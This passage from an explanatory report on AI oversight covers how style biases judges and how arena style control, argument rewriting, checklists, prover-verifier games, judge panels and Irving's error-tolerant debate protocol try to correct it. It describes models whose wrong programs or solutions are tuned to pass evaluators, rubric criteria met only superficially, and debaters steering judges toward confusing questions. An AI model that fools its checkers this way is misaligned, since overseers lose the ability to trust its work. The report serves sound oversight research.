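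This is mainly an argument about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues note that many of the errors current models make in complex research are still fairly easy to catch. The experiment by Wen and colleagues offers some direct evidence for the mechanism. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail in unusual cases, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent of the full set for the untrained model's program.

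## What reduces the effect of presentation, and at what cost

Word limits and verified quotations restrict what debaters can write. Other remedies correct the scores afterwards, rewrite the arguments before anyone reads them, or change how people judge them. Most tests of these remedies have used AI judges, so their effect on human overseers is less certain.

### Subtracting style from the scores

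An arena can let people vote as they like and correct its ranking instead. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, introduced a method called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γz )

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The regression estimates the strengths and γ from the votes, and the ranking uses only the strengths. With several style features, such as length and bold text, each gets its own γ and z.

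LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, about eight times that of lists, which had the next largest at 0.031.

Other arenas have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also controls for how long each answer took to load. The table gives some of the larger changes in rank.

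| Leaderboard | Model | Rank without correction | Rank with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |

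The correction can change a ranking a lot without making it better. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its votes against a rival, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. If γ is 0.25 per standard deviation, the correction estimates that the model would win only 54 percent at equal length. That is fair if the extra length was padding. But if the model used it to explain steps that its rival left out, the correction penalizes the model for a better answer. We can't tell which happened from the votes alone, and LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with quality.

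Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether correcting the French votes brought the ranking closer to tests of ability. For 38 models, the uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and controlling for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation with six narrower benchmarks, although all seven differences could be due to chance. The index has no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't be used to check whether their large moves were justified. They recommend publishing both rankings.

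Loading time is a clearer example of a feature that can accompany quality. Voters on Scale AI's platform favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that Claude models did better on difficult prompts with extended thinking than without it, so some of the slower answers had evidently benefited from the extra time.

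A correction that suits one task may not suit another. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to an uncorrected ranking for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for two more biases in votes from a new source. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had just been talking to. Arena has also tried controlling for emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time.

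All these corrections work only for features that someone has thought of and found a way to count. A program can count bold words much more easily than sentences that are dense enough to discourage checking. The corrections also apply to averages over thousands of votes, so they can't help a judge decide a single debate.

### Rewriting every argument in one style

Overseers can't favour one side's style if a language model has rewritten both sides in the same style. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested a version of this on AI models that decide what a company should do about a customer's complaint. Priest scored each decision 0 for no action, 1 for action without payment and 2 for payment. Priest told language models to rewrite real complaints to US financial companies in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles were meant to sound like writers of different ages,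 places, education and social status.

GPT-4o-mini gave slightly better outcomes to complaints in a college-educated style than to the same complaints in a high-school style, by 0.031 points on average. When it rewrote 18,000 of the texts in one plain, polite style before judging them, that gap fell to 0.002, and the gap between high and low social status fell from 0.024 to 0.003. Facts that mattered, such as a documented error by the bank, still affected the outcomes as much as before.

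The same rewriting reversed the bias of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each outcome. Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, but after the rewriting it favoured younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. The rewritten texts still differed in style because they kept traces of the original vocabulary. A developer who tested the remedy on only one judge could therefore reverse another judge's bias.

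Rewriting also did little to make decisions about individual complaints more consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, the outcomes for two versions of a complaint differed by an average of 0.147 points before rewriting and 0.138 after, a drop that could be chance. Priest suggests that each rewrite is itself a new paraphrase, and the model remains sensitive to small differences in wording. Rewriting every complaint in three styles and averaging the decisions reduced the differences by 18 percent, but averaging three decisions would reduce variation anyway.

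A rewriter can also change the argument. Two other AI models checked a sample of the standardized complaints. In 6.5 percent of them, at least one model flagged a change of fact that could affect the decision. Both models did so in only 0.2 percent, so the true rate is uncertain. Cutting even a few words can change an argument. Suppose a critic of the bus study writes, "On the routes whose timetable did not change, ridership rose by 3 percent." A rewriter that shortens this to "Ridership rose by 3 percent" removes the qualification that made the comparison useful.

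Rewriters can also repair flawed arguments that should lose. For example, "Ridership went up after the fare cut, so the fare cut must be the cause" is a fallacy, but a tactful rewriter might change it to "Ridership went up after the fare cut, which is consistent with the cut having had an effect." The new sentence is true, and a judge who read only that version would never see the mistake. Showing the judge both versions, or letting each debater approve the rewrite of its argument, would make such changes easier to catch. But showing both versions would bring back some of the effect of style, and asking for approval would give debaters another chance to polish their wording.

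Some bad judgments have little to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 mathematics answers by students that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points, apparently because it had trouble following how real students reason.

A more cautious version of this remedy removes only the layout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that people preferred the version of an answer with headings, bold text and similar formatting 57 percent of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. It recommends either making the formatting uniform or telling the judges to ignore it. Uniform formatting seems safer, because the AI graders in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment still took marks off for style after being told to ignore it. The drawback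 is that removing headings and lists can make a long argument harder for people to follow.

### Checking one claim at a time

Overseers can't overlook an awkward claim if they have to give a verdict on it. In the earlier example, three overseers who each checked three of a report's ten claims at random had a 66 percent chance of catching the false one. If each is instead assigned three claims that the others don't check, together they cover nine of the ten, and the chance rises to 90 percent without taking any more of their time.

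Checking each claim separately can miss mistakes in the inferences that connect them. The passenger counts for January and July could both be accurate, so an overseer who checked each of them would approve the bus report and miss the mistake of comparing the two months. A checklist therefore needs an entry for each inference as well as each fact. On ChangeMyView, one of the most common objections was that a sentence was true but didn't support the main claim.

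Giving AI judges a list of criteria may keep them from rewarding length for its own sake. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges marked answers against such a list. Longer answers to the same question got higher marks, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but this seems to be because they met more of the criteria, which usually takes more words. One family of models averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, while another averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520. With only two families of models, though, other weaknesses in the longer answers could have hidden a preference for length.

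Scoring qualities such as accuracy and language separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, may help human raters less than AI raters. When Wu and Aji tested this, it significantly improved the judgments of AI raters, especially about factual accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers. Scoring accuracy separately doesn't give a hurried person the time or knowledge to judge it correctly.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested two simple procedures for checking an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

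They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a model's help had seemed to do well. They attribute this to people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions, and the model is right 80 percent of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. That person would be right 88 percent of the time (40 + 0.8 × 60), more often than the model, without checking any of its arguments. They would accept all the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer, however well or badly it presented them.

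Checklists also require someone to know in advance what a good argument should contain. That is realistic for an exam question, but much harder for a new kind of safety argument. And if training rewards a model for satisfying ten criteria, the model may learn to mention all ten without dealing properly with any of them.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Instead of helping the reader, developers can train the writer to produce arguments that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems:

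1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems whose answers are known.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In its sneaky role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again on solutions of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

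The sneaky prover makes style a worse guide to correctness. If the verifier starts to rate confident, tidy solutions highly, the sneaky prover will write wrong solutions in that style, and the verifier has to recognize them by something other than style. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

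Training the prover only to get the right answer made it more accurate but made its solutions harder for people to check. A round of training for checkability kept the solutions as easy to check as they were at the start, but achieved only about half the improvement in accuracy. A developer might accept the smaller improvement for a safety report that people have to review, but would probably be reluctant to do so for a product that competes on ability.

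Kirchner et al. used known answers to train the verifier, but overseers need the most help with questions whose answers nobody knows. When Kenton et al. and Wells et al. rewarded solvers without using known answers, their critics learned to exploit the judge. The verifier's reliability seems to depend largely on known answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on questions of policy or safety.

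### Panels of judges

Using several judges is simpler, and it seemed to work well for people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. They combined judgments into panels and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The panels were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards.

Most of that gain came from the debate. In the same pool of judgments, individuals were right 61.3 percent of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added only about four points. Simple majority voting reached 62.5 percent, barely better than an individual. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

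Weighting votes by confidence makes sense when confident people are more often right, as they were here. Of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 percent were correct. But easy-to-read text can also raise people's confidence, and judges in the same study became more confident but no more accurate after hearing from a single consultant. If one side's wording makes its supporters more confident, weighted voting will give that wording extra influence.

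Panels help only if their members make different mistakes, as Voudouris argued about juries for AI debates. The table compares two invented cases in which each judge is right 60 percent of the time. In the first, each judge has a 60 percent chance of being right in every debate, independently of the other judges. In the second, the wrong side writes better in half of the debates, and judges are right 40 percent of the time in those debates and 80 percent in the others.

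| Judges on the panel | Majority right, same chance in every debate | Majority right, wording misleads in half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% |

The large panel in the second case is worse than a single judge. When the wording misleads people, the panel's majority is almost always wrong, while a single judge would still have decided correctly 40 percent of the time despite the better writing. The majority is almost always right when the wording doesn't mislead people.

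Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges also suggest that a panel's variety matters more than its size. Increasing panels from three to seven judges did not significantly change accuracy. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be chance. When the seven judges were a mix of models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

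In the panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. With three judges, 25.8 percent of minority judges with the right answer switched to the majority's view, compared with 17.7 percent of those with the wrong answer. In the mixed panels, minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer. Requiring everyone to agree lowered the accuracy of three identical judges from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

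Different AI models don't necessarily respond to wording in different ways. All six AI reviewers in the experiment by Vasu and colleagues favoured confident papers, so a panel of those six would have favoured them too. Human panels might benefit from combining specialists, who can read a field's jargon easily, with lay judges, who are less likely to take plain language as a sign of an outsider. None of these experiments tested that. Another possibility is to show each panel member a different rewording of the same debate, so that no single phrase can influence all of them.

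### Debates that tolerate wrong human answers

Irving's 2025 proposal for UK AISI accepts that people will make systematic mistakes and tries to design a debate that still works. It assumes that people answer most questions correctly, but that nobody knows which answers are wrong:

P( H(x) is wrong ) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

H(x) is a person's answer to question x, μ is a collection of questions, and ε is the largest share of wrong answers the debate has to tolerate.

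In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. When their argument reaches a question that people can answer, they use the human answer. But Bob can choose a rule that picks out at most a share ε of the questions in μ, and if one of those questions comes up, he can replace the human answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would still hold under any set of human mistakes of that size.

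For example, Alice might claim that the fare cut raised ridership. If her whole case depends on people agreeing that January and July are comparable, Bob can overrule that one answer and win. If she also points to a nearby town that kept its old fares and to a survey of new passengers, Bob has to overrule answers about those too, and may use up his allowance.

This protection would also make Alice lose debates about true statements that depend on a single decisive answer. The clear version of the bus objection is one example, because it depends entirely on whether people accept that ridership rises every summer.

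Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to overrule the human answer, then reset him to the saved state so that his answers stay consistent. They can also ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many human answers. Irving notes that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

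Mistakes caused by wording are harder to tolerate than random ones, because asking more people doesn't average them out. Debaters also influence what people are asked, so they can steer towards questions people get wrong.

Suppose that 1 percent of ordinary questions have a certain confusing form, and that people get 90 percent of these wrong but answer every question without that form correctly. Their overall error rate is 0.9 percent, which is below an ε of 1 percent. A debater who learned to put half of its questions in the confusing form would raise the error rate to 45 percent. The original assumption about ordinary questions would still be true, but it would no longer limit the error rate on the questions the debater asks.

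Irving recognizes this problem. Developers could instead observe which questions trained debaters ask and measure people's mistakes on those. But then they would have to assume that people rarely make mistakes on these questions, even though debaters have had a reason to make them confusing.

A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of these questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers. The commenter also worried that Bob might be allowed to overrule too many answers. Questions about one town's buses are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every human answer that mattered to the bus debate and still stay within his limit, which would make it impossible for Alice to win.

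One reply was that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If developers know μ, they can estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with the experts' answers on a sample of questions. This would catch mistakes made in haste but not those the experts share, and experts also have preferences about wording.

The reply's other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This gives developers a value to use, but it is the largest error rate at which the debates still produce useful work, and people may make mistakes more often than that.
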